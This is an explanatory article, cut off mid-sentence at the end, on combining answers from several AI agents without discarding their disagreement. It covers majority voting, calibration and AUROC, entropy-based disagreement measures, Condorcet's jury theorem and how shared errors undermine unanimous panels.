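# Combining predictions from several AI agents without discarding their disagreement

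## What averaging and majority voting leave out

Aggregation turns several answers to one question into a single answer. Juries do this with votes, weather services with rival forecasts, and, since language models became cheap to run, people have done it with AI too. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer may ask a second chatbot and then a third. A developer may run one model many times on a problem and keep the most common answer, a technique called self-consistency. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the example of several diagnostic systems examining a medical scan, where one may find nothing concerning while another raises the possibility of cancer.

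People usually combine the agents' answers by averaging them or taking a majority vote. Both methods give the user a single output without showing how far apart the answers were. Other methods keep that disagreement and use it.

### Agents, panels and votes

An agent is one AI system, or one separately prompted run of a system, that gives its own answer to a question. A panel is the set of agents that receive the same question. Agents in a panel can share the same model. In *DiscoUQ*, Jiang (2026) built a panel of five from a single language model, Qwen3.5-27B, by giving it five different sets of instructions: reason analytically, play devil's advocate, rely on knowledge, rely on intuition, and check systematically.

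An aggregation rule turns the agents' answers into one output. Under majority voting, the most common answer wins, so if three agents answer yes and two answer no, the output is yes. A split is any result in which the agents do not all give the same answer. Splits are common. Jiang's five agents split on 1,624 of 2,750 benchmark questions (59 percent), even though the same model produced every vote.

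The study of majority voting goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on when a majority is more reliable than its members. Multi-agent debate, where agents discuss a question over several rounds, typically ends with a majority vote. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examines cases where the minority has the right answer and the vote suppresses it.

Sasahara and colleagues point out that a vote on a yes-or-no question reduces the panel's answers to a single bit and discards the distribution of votes. A panel that voted 5 to 0 and a panel that voted 3 to 2 produce the same "yes".

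Some systems partly address this by reporting the winning side's share of the vote as a confidence figure, so that 3 to 2 becomes 60 percent and 4 to 1 becomes 80 percent. This helps, but the figure is coarse, because with five agents and two possible answers it can only be 60, 80 or 100 percent. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes more generally that the precision of an agreement score depends on the number of samples.

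The vote share also does not reflect why the agents disagreed. Jiang imagines two questions that each split a panel 3 to 2. On one, the two dissenting agents rely on different evidence from the majority and argue weakly. On the other, they bring in important information that the majority overlooked. Vote counting gives the majority answer 60 percent in both cases, although most people would trust it less in the second.

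### Two panels with the same average

Agents can also give probabilities instead of bare answers. The simplest way to combine these is the linear pool, a plain or weighted average. The weighted version multiplies each agent's probability by a weight and adds up the products, with weights that sum to one. If one agent gives 0.7 with a weight of two thirds and another gives 0.4 with a weight of one third, the pooled probability is 0.6.

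Two hypothetical panels, each with five equally weighted agents, face the same kind of question, such as whether a supplier will deliver by Friday.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of "yes" | 0.58, 0.60, 0.60, 0.61, 0.61 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Linear pool | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Majority answer | yes | yes |
| Votes, counting anything above 0.5 as yes | 5 to 0 | 3 to 2 |
| Vote share as confidence | 100% | 60% |

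Someone who sees only the average or only the majority answer cannot tell these panels apart. In Panel A, all five agents think a delivery is slightly more likely than not. In Panel B, the estimate closest to 0.60 is 0.9, and two agents think a delivery is unlikely. Those two may have seen a report of a strike at the port, or they may have misread the question, but someone who sees only the average has no reason to check.

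The vote share does separate the panels, but it assigns 100 percent to Panel A, where no agent went above 0.61, because turning each probability into a vote discards how sure the agent was. It still keeps a rough trace of the disagreement, which averaging loses even though it takes each agent's degree of confidence into account.

0.60 may still be the right answer for Panel B. The linear pool can sensibly be read as the probability of "yes" for someone who picks one agent at random and believes it. Someone who has to bet now, at fixed stakes, needs only one probability, so the agents' disagreement matters to them only if it shows that this probability should be something other than 0.60.

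Most decisions leave room to find out more. The buyer waiting for the delivery can read the agents' reasons, phone the supplier or ask a colleague who knows the port. This may gain little with Panel A, since its agents agree. With Panel B, ten minutes spent on why two agents dissent could raise or lower the probability a great deal. The spread of the answers is therefore relevant to whether to look further, even when it doesn't change the best current estimate.

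### How to judge a confidence figure

To claim that one aggregation rule beats another, researchers need a way to score the confidence figures the rules produce. They look at two properties, and the figures can easily have one without the other.

The first is calibration, the match between stated probability and observed frequency. If a system attaches 70 percent to a hundred answers and about seventy of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers it holds. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) writes it as

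ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a system gives ten answers at 0.9, of which seven are right, and ten at 0.6, of which six are right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, each bin holds half the answers, and the ECE is 0.10. Lower is better. On Jiang's four benchmarks the plain vote share had an average ECE of 0.084, which means that it missed the true accuracy by roughly eight percentage points.

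The other property is discrimination, which is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* explains it as how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect.

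For a small set of answers, one can calculate AUROC by counting pairs of one right and one wrong answer, using the formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025). Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. In Jiang's experiment, vote share had an average AUROC of 0.770.

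*DiscoUQ* shows that two confidence scores can have the same AUROC but very different calibration errors. Jiang compared the vote share with a score based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the votes divide. On a yes-or-no question, the entropy score is 1 for a unanimous panel, about 0.28 for a 4-to-1 split and about 0.03 for a 3-to-2 split, while the vote share is 1, 0.8 and 0.6. Both scores put these results in the same order, so both had an AUROC of 0.647 on StrategyQA, a set of 687 yes-or-no questions. But the calibration error was 0.095 for the vote share and 0.338 for the entropy score. A confidence of 3 percent is too low for an answer that three out of five agents support.

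Researchers disagree on whether calibration or AUROC deserves more weight. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that AUROC is harder to interpret and less useful in deployment, because it doesn't show whether the confidence values themselves are meaningful. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* relies on AUROC because a signal can rank answers well even when its scale is off. This reasoning has some merit, since rescaling against past results can correct the values but can't fix a bad ranking. But a person who reads "90 percent" on a screen needs the scale to have been corrected already.

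A system can also be well calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the extreme case of a system that attaches the same confidence to every answer. If that confidence equals the system's overall accuracy, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though it is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

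An average can be well calibrated and still hide useful information. In a hypothetical set of 200 questions, half produce panels like A and half produce panels like B, and "yes" is correct for 45 of the A questions and 75 of the B questions. The average forecast is 0.60 for every question, and "yes" is correct for 120 of the 200, so the average is perfectly calibrated. Someone who could see the individual answers would do better by predicting 0.45 for panels like A and 0.75 for panels like B. These numbers are made up. Real splits might carry less information, or "yes" might be correct more often for panels like A, but a system that stores only the average can never find out.

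### Three uses for disagreement

Dissent-aware aggregation is aggregation whose output keeps or uses the disagreement among the agents. There are three things that a system can do with it:

- use it inside the calculation, so that it changes the stated confidence or the answer;
- show it to the person who decides;
- let it trigger another action, such as abstention, where the system gives no answer, or escalation, where the case goes to a human.

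A system can do any one of these without the others. For Panel B, one system might change 0.60 to another figure and print only that, so the user never learns of the split. Another might print 0.60 with the five probabilities underneath and leave the user to interpret them. A third might pass the case to a human reviewer without revealing any agent's answer, to encourage a fresh opinion. Sasahara and colleagues draw part of this distinction by separating aggregation (how well a panel's majority performs) from disclosure (how to present the split behind it).

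When the agents split, Jiang's method has the language model read their reasoning and score it on such things as how much new information the minority brought and how sound its argument was. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, then turns those scores and the vote share into a probability that the majority is right. Two 3-to-2 splits can therefore get different probabilities.

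*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tests disagreement between runs as a trigger for withholding an answer. The experiment used existing records of agents that had run several times on each question, sampled three runs per question, and compared two policies. Taking the majority answer raised accuracy by 0 to 2 percentage points over a single run. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models. The comparison somewhat favors the stricter policy, which answered only 54 to 62 percent of the questions and could skip hard ones, while majority voting had to answer them all. Someone still has to deal with the unanswered questions. Even so, the three runs were much more useful for flagging doubtful answers than for choosing an answer by vote.

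Perplexity, an AI search company, already sells a product that shows users where models disagree. It launched the feature, Model Council, in February 2026. According to CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem*, it sent a user's question to three models at once, for example Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0. A further model, the synthesiser, read the three responses, resolved conflicts where it could and wrote a single answer that marked where the models agreed and where they differed. By late July, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Avec Model Council, Perplexity fait du tokenmaxxing un argument produit*, Perplexity had extended the feature to its Computer platform, let users choose up to eight models and opened it to individual subscribers on the $20-a-month Pro plan. At launch, individuals had needed the $200 Max plan.

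*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, describes a mode in which an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a complete report. A judge model then summarises where the reports agree, where they diverge and what each contributes alone. Microsoft's help page lists the mode, under the name Model Council, as part of an early-access programme.

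In both designs, the reader learns of the disagreement through another model's account, which can miss or understate a conflict. Perplexity's synthesiser is meant to resolve conflicts before it writes the answer, whereas Microsoft's users keep both full reports next to the summary and can check whether the judge model left something out. Experiments on users would be needed to show how many of them do.

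## Measuring disagreement and telling its kinds apart

A written summary of where agents differ can help a reader, but a system needs a numerical measure of disagreement to set a confidence figure or decide when to call a human. Some measures count only the agents' votes, while others use their probabilities.

### From vote counts to entropy

If k of n agents back the leading answer to a yes-or-no question, the vote share is k/n and the margin is 2k − n, the votes for the leading answer minus the votes for the other. Panel A has a margin of 5 and Panel B a margin of 1. The two measures carry the same information when panels are the same size, but panels of different sizes can have the same margin and different vote shares, since a margin of 1 can mean 3 to 2 or 51 to 50.

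Variance uses the probabilities. It is the average squared distance of each agent's probability p_i from the panel's mean p̄:

variance = (1/n) × Σ (p_i − p̄)²

In Panel B, three agents' predictions are 0.3 above the mean of 0.60 and the other two are 0.4 and 0.5 below it, so the variance is (3 × 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.136. The variance in Panel A is about 0.0001.

Another measure starts from entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

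H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 bits when an agent is certain and 1 bit when it gives 0.5. The measure is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the agents:

D = H(p̄) − (1/n) × Σ H(p_i)

Both panels average 0.60, which has an entropy H(0.60) of 0.971 bits. In Panel B, the agents at 0.9 and 0.1 each have an entropy of 0.469 bits and the agent at 0.2 has 0.722, so the agents' average entropy is 0.520. Subtracting this from 0.971 leaves 0.451 bits. In Panel A, each agent's entropy is close to that of the average prediction, so the difference is almost zero.

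| Measure | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Margin | 5 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.0001 | 0.136 |
| Entropy of the average (bits) | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Average entropy of the agents (bits) | 0.971 | 0.520 |
| Difference, D (bits) | 0.0004 | 0.451 |

Statisticians call D the Jensen-Shannon divergence. In *CUSP*, Yu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) extend it to models that answer questions about images in free text. They sample ten answers from each model and use a language model to group answers that mean the same thing. The share of a model's answers in each group serves as that model's probability for the group, and D is calculated by the same subtraction as before. In their experiments, the entropy of the average was the best signal of errors for panels of small models (AUROC 0.764) and D was the best for panels of commercial models (0.819), which is a reason to store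 both.

### Disagreement between agents and doubt within each one

D measures disagreement because it captures how much the choice of agent matters to the person who picks one at random and believes it. Before the pick, their uncertainty about the answer is the entropy of the average prediction. After the pick, it is the entropy of the chosen agent's prediction. D is the average drop from the first to the second. The choice hardly matters in Panel A, but in Panel B it determines whether the person expects a delivery.

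D is also the average of the agents' individual distances from the pooled forecast, if one measures distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

p_i log₂ (p_i / p̄) + (1 − p_i) log₂ ((1 − p_i) / (1 − p̄))

In Panel B this comes to 0.33 bits for each agent at 0.9, 0.48 for the agent at 0.2 and 0.79 for the agent at 0.1. The average is again 0.45. So D is zero only when every agent gives the same probability, and its parts show which agent differs most from the rest.

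D and variance can rank disagreements differently. Two agents at 0.5 and 0.6 have the same variance as two agents at 0.9 and 1.0, but D is 0.007 bits for the first pair and 0.052 bits for the second, because D gives the same ten-percentage-point gap more weight near certainty. This makes sense if the agents' near-certain predictions are reliable, but much less if the agents are overconfident. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) addresses this by calibrating each of its five models before computing D.

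Machine-learning researchers usually interpret the two parts more strongly, calling the average entropy "aleatoric" uncertainty (chance in the world) and D "epistemic" uncertainty (ignorance that more data could remove). Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) object in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that D doesn't behave like a measure of ignorance. D is only 0.28 bits for a learner that considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible, which is the usual way to represent knowing nothing. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit for a learner that is sure the outcome is either guaranteed or impossible but doesn't know which. They conclude that D measures conflict, so their objection gives little reason not to use it to measure conflict within a panel.

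A low D doesn't mean there is nothing left to learn. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case where all the training examples come from one region and the question comes from another. A hidden coin determines the answer in the second region and has no effect in the first. Well-trained models would all answer 0.5, so D would be zero, even though a single observation from the second region would settle the question. Young also shows that in other training regimes the spread among models reflects their random starting values. The thyroid study therefore uses D as a working score of disagreement, without claiming to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

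### Equally accurate models that conflict

Models with the same overall accuracy can still disagree on individual cases, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. A set of models with nearly equal accuracy is called a Rashomon set. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) built such sets by fine-tuning the same model many times with different random seeds. For each task, they kept 100 versions with error rates within three percentage points of the best. These versions had the same training data, so their disagreements came from random variation in training, such as the order of the examples.

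Banerjee and colleagues also measure how fragile a prediction is. They take the distance of the average probability from 0.5, which would be 0.10 for both Panel A and Panel B, and subtract how much the models' outputs change when the input changes slightly. A case can therefore get a poor score even if all the models agree on it.

Models can also agree on cases that people find unclear. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight image classifiers with human labels. For 50.4 percent of images in an everyday set and 33.5 percent in a set of facial expressions, all eight models gave the same label but people disagreed. The first figure overstates the contrast, because 51 people labelled each everyday image and a single slip by one of them counts as disagreement. But even on a continuous scale, individual models' uncertainty had only a weak to moderate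 rank correlation with human disagreement (0.24 to 0.55). Measures of conflict between the models did only modestly better.

### What a split can consist of

None of these numbers shows why the agents differ. Panel B's five probabilities fit several stories.

- The two dissenting agents may have made a slip, such as checking the wrong Friday. Asking them again may be enough.
- They may have different evidence, such as the report of a strike at the port. Someone can give the report to the other three.
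- They may read the question differently. If "deliver" could mean leaving the warehouse or arriving at the buyer's door, someone has to reword it.

A delivery forecast is a factual question, so a conflict of values needs another example. Suppose the supplier was late because it sent its drivers home during a heatwave, and the buyer asks whether to drop the supplier. Five agents could agree on what happened and still disagree about how much punctuality should count against the drivers' safety. More facts or clearer wording might not resolve that disagreement, in which case someone with the authority to decide has to do so.

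Researchers who study human labelling draw similar distinctions. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates three problems: annotators don't follow the instructions (error), the instructions are incomplete (ambiguity), or the data don't contain the answer (impossibility). Retraining annotators helps only with errors. In an example from *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), annotators can label "Berlin" in "Berlin decided" as a place or an organisation unless the instructions cover city names that stand for governments. The same paper notes that whether a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the text alone may not reveal. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) further distinguishes random variation from systematic differences, which a model can learn to predict.

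Some disagreements come from errors or from answers that are both true. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators reviewed their own disagreements. They had originally given identical answers on 34 to 82 percent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where both answers were true, agreement was at least 72 percent on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations of the comment.

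### Sorting splits by reasoning and conclusion

A vote count can't separate these kinds, so some methods also examine the agents' reasoning. Jiang's DiscoUQ uses the reasoning to adjust a probability. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, use it to choose what the system does next. They study content moderation, where each agent writes a justification and votes to keep or remove a comment.

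The method turns each agent's justification into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the similarity over all pairs of agents. If the average reaches a threshold, the reasoning counts as similar. The method also checks whether the leading answer's vote share reaches a second threshold. The two results combine to give four states, each with a default action. The last two columns of the table show the results of a test in June 2026.

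| State | Reasoning | Conclusions | Default action | Comments | Mean human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | similar | agree | accept automatically | 24 | 0.638 |
| Divergent agreement | different | agree | accept, and keep the different explanations | 118 | 0.351 |
| Divergent disagreement | different | disagree | seek context or deliberate again | 382 | 0.751 |
| Convergent disagreement | similar | disagree | escalate to a human | 76 | 0.782 |

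The case for escalating convergent disagreement is that agents who describe a comment in the same way but reach opposite decisions are probably weighing values differently. If their descriptions differ too, they may lack context, and a human reviewer might lack it as well. Other rules can override the defaults. Any case that is high-risk or legally requires human review goes to a human, while a low-risk case that would be expensive to escalate can go through with its explanations attached.

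For the test, Wawer and Chudziak took 600 comments from a hate-speech corpus that preserves each human annotator's rating. Five agents running on the same base model judged every comment, each told to focus on a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or law. Human disagreement rose across the states in the order they had predicted, from divergent agreement to convergent disagreement.

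They then tried to flag the comments on which people disagreed most. They measured success with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged comments that were among the most disputed) and recall (the share of the most disputed comments that were flagged). Using the four states gave an F1 of 0.548, compared with 0.503 for a measure that used only how much the reasoning differed and 0.401 for random flagging.

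This is a small gain over a weak baseline. Random flagging had a precision of 0.333, so about a third of the comments were in the target group, and a rule that flagged every comment would have had an F1 of about 0.50. The test also didn't measure the escalation rule itself. The target group had around 200 comments and convergent disagreement contained only 76, so to reach a recall of 0.845 the flagged set must have included many comments from other states. The F1 score is therefore no evidence that the two kinds of disagreement need different treatment, and human disagreement differed by only 0.031 between them.

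The rule for convergent agreement is harder to defend. Wawer and Chudziak call this the easy case and would automate it, but human disagreement there was 0.638, much closer to the two disagreement states than to divergent agreement. This could be partly chance, since the state held only 24 comments. However, *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026), a larger study, found a similar average of 0.59 across 41 comments in this state. Perhaps agents on the same model sometimes miss the same things, which also makes their reasoning similar. About 4 percent of the comments in each study fell in this state, so having people check them would add little work.

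The larger study, from October, used 1,000 test comments and set its thresholds on separate data. The task was to identify the quarter of comments with the most human disagreement. Flagging every comment would score 0.40, while the four states scored 0.59 and the magnitude measure 0.51. Wawer and Chudziak repeated the test with three base models and found gains of 0.07 to 0.09 with each. This partly answers the objection about relying on one model, although each panel still ran on a single model.

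The gain vanished when all five agents received the same instructions (−0.01), so the signal depends on the viewpoints the designers assign. An agent told to protect free expression has a reason to vote "keep" before it reads the comment, so some of the disagreement may come from the instructions. The October study also counted four votes out of five as agreement, so a single dissenting agent could not put a case in either disagreement state, even if it was the only one to detect something important.

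The states can't be used to identify a conflict of values either. In one comment from the October study, the writer complains that "these people" have lost touch with reality and are "destroying everything we built". The agents noted the same features, but those focused on harm and community norms voted to remove the comment, while those focused on free expression and law voted to keep it. The split looks like a clash between protection and free speech, but it could also come from missing context. Nobody can tell from the comment who "these people" are, and knowing might have settled the matter. Wawer and Chudziak accept that their method can't distinguish between these explanations. High disagreement among human annotators doesn't distinguish between them either, since annotators also disagree over missing context.

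### Measuring dispersion when no answer is uniquely correct

Some tasks have several defensible answers and nothing to vote on. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) studied one of them, psychotherapeutic case formulation, in which a clinician explains a patient's difficulties through a school of therapy. The researchers gave fifteen invented cases to sixteen models from ten families. Each model chose from ten therapeutic frameworks and wrote its own reading without seeing the other models' readings. After removing faulty outputs, they had 7,082 texts from 450 runs.

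The Vendi Score measures dispersion by estimating how many distinct texts a collection amounts to. The calculation uses a table of similarities between every pair of texts, with each entry divided by the number of texts. The eigenvalues of this table, which describe how its variation spreads over independent directions, add up to 1. The score is e raised to the power of their entropy. Sixteen texts score 1 if they are identical and 16 if they are wholly unrelated. Two texts with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of about 1.38.

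The sixteen models averaged 1.69 voices and repeated runs of a single model gave 1.43, so the fifteen additional models added about a quarter of a voice. The real gain may be somewhat larger, because the single-model runs mixed different orderings of the framework list, which made their figure slightly too high.

Texts about the same patient, written in Spanish to the same template, will resemble each other whatever they recommend, so 1.69 is not a count of opinions. Runs in which the models chose the most varied frameworks scored 1.70, and runs in which they mostly chose the same one scored 1.64. Vega-Barbas and colleagues infer that the list of frameworks doesn't explain the convergence. Alternatively, the score may barely reflect a difference that a therapist would consider important.

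The researchers also gave each model a dissent score, equal to 1 minus its average similarity to the other models in the run. Model identity explained 47.2 percent of the variation in this score, and the case explained 19.9 percent. But which model stood out most depended on the panel. GPT-4o was the most divergent in 67 percent of runs in an earlier panel of three, but in only 20 percent of runs in the panel of sixteen, where two newly added models stood out more often. If an interface labels one model "the dissenter", that label partly depends on which other models were included.

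The seven cases written to allow several readings scored 1.675 for dispersion, slightly below the 1.695 of six cases meant to have one shared but ineffective framework. The open cases would be expected to score higher, but the difference is small and could easily be chance. The measure may not detect openness to interpretation, or the cases may have been less open than their author intended, since no independent therapist rated them for it. Dispersion varied more with the patient's problem, from 1.632 for trauma to 1.768 for depression. The scores also don't measure quality, so a model whose reading differs from the others may have written the most perceptive one or the worst.

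## What agreement and disagreement show about who is right

If agents disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. The split doesn't show which one, though the majority may well be right. A unanimous vote doesn't even show whether any agent is wrong, because five agents who all found the right answer and five who all made the same mistake produce the same 5-to-0 vote. How strongly either result supports an answer depends on how accurate the agents are and how often they fail on the same questions.

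### Splits among independent agents

Condorcet's theorem, published in 1785, describes the simplest case. A question has two possible answers, and each agent picks the right one with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority in a panel of three or more agents is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches 100 percent as the panel grows. With p = 0.7, the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time in a panel of three, 83.7 percent in a panel of five and 93.8 percent in a panel of thirteen. If p is below one half, adding agents makes the majority less likely to be right.

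Sasahara and colleagues ask what a user of such a panel would see. They call a split visible when each side has at least two votes, since a lone vote could be one agent's slip. With K agents and q = 1 − p, only four results fail this test: no agent is right, exactly one is, all but one are, or all are. Subtracting their probabilities from 1 gives

P(visible split) = 1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p)

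For 20 agents with an accuracy of 0.9, the middle term is negligible and the last is 0.9^19 × 2.9, or about 0.39. The panel therefore splits visibly on about 61 percent of questions, although its majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time. If lone dissenters count too, the panel splits on 88 percent. Splits are this common because twenty agents who each err one time in ten make an average of two errors per question. Treating every split as a sign that the majority is wrong would therefore almost always be a mistake.

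As the panel grows, wrong majorities and near-unanimous votes both become rarer, but at different rates. A near-unanimous vote usually needs almost every agent to be right, so its probability shrinks roughly like p^K. A wrong majority usually comes from a near tie. Each particular tied vote has probability (pq)^(K/2), and the number of ways to arrange one grows roughly like 2^K, so the probability of a wrong majority shrinks like (2√(pq))^K. The two rates are equal when p = 2√(pq), so p = 4q, or p = 4/5. Below that accuracy, near-unanimous votes eventually become rarer than wrong majorities, which makes visible splits more common than right majorities; at 4/5 or above, this never happens. The change starts at 14 agents for p = 0.7 and at 6 agents for p = 0.6.

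Adding agents past this boundary still makes the majority more reliable. With 14 agents of accuracy 0.7, the panel splits visibly on 95.3 percent of questions and its majority is right on 93.8 percent. Both happen on 89 percent of questions.

The boundary also applies to accuracy on a single question, which nobody knows. Sasahara and colleagues mix equal numbers of hard questions (p = 0.51) and easy ones (p = 0.89), for an average of 0.7. With 14 agents, right majorities are now more common than visible splits (76.5 percent against 73.2), so a benchmark average isn't enough to tell which side of the boundary a panel is on.

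How often a panel splits doesn't show which side to believe, because swapping p and q leaves the formula unchanged. Twenty agents who are each right only 10 percent of the time also split visibly on 61 percent of questions, but their majority is almost always wrong.

### What a margin is worth

The votes on a particular question are more useful than the panel's average record. Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and h agents vote yes while k vote no. If yes is right, the probability of those votes is p^h × q^k. If no is right, it is q^h × p^k. Dividing one by the other gives the odds in favour of yes:

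odds = (p/q)^(h − k)

Once the votes are known, the probability that the majority is right depends on the margin and not on the size of the panel, because each no vote cancels a yes vote. For a vote of 8 to 6 at an accuracy of 0.7, the odds are (0.7/0.3)² = 5.44, which makes the probability 5.44/6.44, or 0.845. Votes of 2 to 0 and 51 to 49 give the same probability. Before the 8-to-6 vote was seen, the probability that the majority would be right was 0.938. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2002) traces the dependence on the margin to a formula of Condorcet's and examines its implications.

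For five agents with an accuracy of 0.7, the formula gives:

| Vote | Margin | Vote share | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 5 | 100% | 98.6% |
| 4 to 1 | 3 | 80% | 92.7% |
| 3 to 2 | 1 | 60% | 70.0% |

A 3-to-2 vote provides exactly as much evidence as one agent's answer. For both splits, the vote share is lower than the majority's chance of being right, so a system that reports it as confidence would make independent agents look less reliable than they are.

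The margin rule assumes, among other things, that yes and no start out equally likely. If yes is right 10 percent of the time, an 8-to-6 vote for yes raises its probability to just 38 percent.

The user also has to know how accurate the agents are. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, drop that assumption and find that panel size matters again. For example, if the agents' accuracy is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9, the majority is 87 percent likely to be right after a 2-to-0 vote but only 69 percent likely after an 8-to-6 vote. Agents with an accuracy of 0.9 would hardly ever vote 8 to 6, so the split is evidence that these agents' accuracy is 0.6.

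Finally, the agents must be equally good at recognising a yes and a no. List shows that the margin result can fail without this symmetry, and that a minority can then be more likely to be right than the majority. Suppose five agents read a scan, and each flags 60 percent of scans with cancer and 5 percent of healthy scans. A flag multiplies the odds of cancer by 12, while an all-clear multiplies them by 0.42. If two agents flag the scan and three clear it, the odds rise by a factor of about 10.7. If cancer and no cancer were equally likely beforehand, the two agents that flagged the scan are right 91 percent of the time.

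### A shared fault behind a unanimous vote

Independence matters more than any of these. Suppose a shared fault makes all the agents wrong on 5 percent of yes-or-no questions, and each agent is right 80 percent of the time on the rest. The fault could be a false claim they all learned or an out-of-date document they all read.

For a panel of five, the probability of a unanimous right answer is 0.95 × 0.8⁵ = 0.311. The probability of a unanimous wrong one is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2⁵ = 0.0503, nearly all of it from the fault. A unanimous panel is therefore right 0.311/0.362 = 86 percent of the time. Without the fault, it would have been right 99.9 percent of the time. The same calculation for other panel sizes gives:

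| Agents | How often they are unanimous | Unanimous panel is right | Majority is right, over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 89% | 85% |
| 5 | 36% | 86% | 89% |
| 9 | 18% | 72% | 93% |
| 15 | 8% | 40% | 95% |

The majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows, up to the 95 percent ceiling that the fault sets. Unanimity becomes less trustworthy as the panel grows beyond three agents, because the agents less often all agree without the fault. Fifteen agents with an accuracy of 0.8 are all right on only 3.5 percent of fault-free questions, while the fault makes them all give the same wrong answer on 5 percent of all questions.

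A single dissenter can make the majority more credible. In this model the fault, when present, affects every agent, so a 14-to-1 vote means the fault is absent and the fourteen are almost certainly right. The effect is weaker if agents can escape the fault. If each agent has a 5 percent chance of escaping it, the majority is right in 59 percent of 15-to-0 votes and 87 percent of 14-to-1 votes.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect outside AI. In one example, a laboratory tests whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy by looking for a trace element typical of British clay. Each test is wrong 30 percent of the time. One pot in a hundred was contaminated with the element during production, and such a pot tests positive 90 percent of the time wherever it was made. Five positive tests in a row make a British origin about 95 percent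 likely. Further positives make contamination more likely, and they lower the figure towards 50 percent because a contaminated pot's results don't depend on its origin. In the example with AI agents, the limit is zero because the fault makes every agent wrong.

Gunn and colleagues' analysis of police line-ups uses error rates from experiments in which witnesses missed the culprit 48 percent of the time and picked an innocent suspect about 13 percent of the time. If even one line-up in 10,000 is biased so that witnesses pick the suspect 90 percent of the time, ten witnesses who all pick the suspect are weaker evidence of guilt than three who do. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in the Talmud that a defendant went free if the judges of the Sanhedrin unanimously found them guilty. However, the Talmud's own reason for the rule is that the court had to postpone the sentence to the next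 day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

Agents can share errors without sharing a single fault. Sasahara and colleagues simulated 14 agents with an accuracy of 0.7 whose errors had a common random component. If the agents were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. A correlation of 0.2 in the simulated component raised this to about one in 2,000, and a correlation of 0.5 raised it to one in 66. Visible splits fell from 95 percent of questions with independent agents to 82.5 percent at the lower correlation and 63 percent at the higher one. So if a panel splits less often than independent agents would, its members may share errors. This is only a hint, since easy questions also reduce splits and some correlated panels split more often than independent ones.

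All of this depends on how common shared faults are. If the fault in the example affected one question in 2,000, a unanimous panel of fifteen would be right 98.6 percent of the time.

### How often language models fail together

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven model families whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as the right answer. The average model was right 67.5 percent of the time. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of nine such models would be right about 94 percent of the time if all they shared was a tendency to find the same pairs hard. The actual majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 percent.

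To count effective votes, Kohli marked every answer as 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right, then calculated the correlation between the marks of each pair of models. The average correlation, φ, was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling, due to Leslie Kish, turns this into a number of votes:

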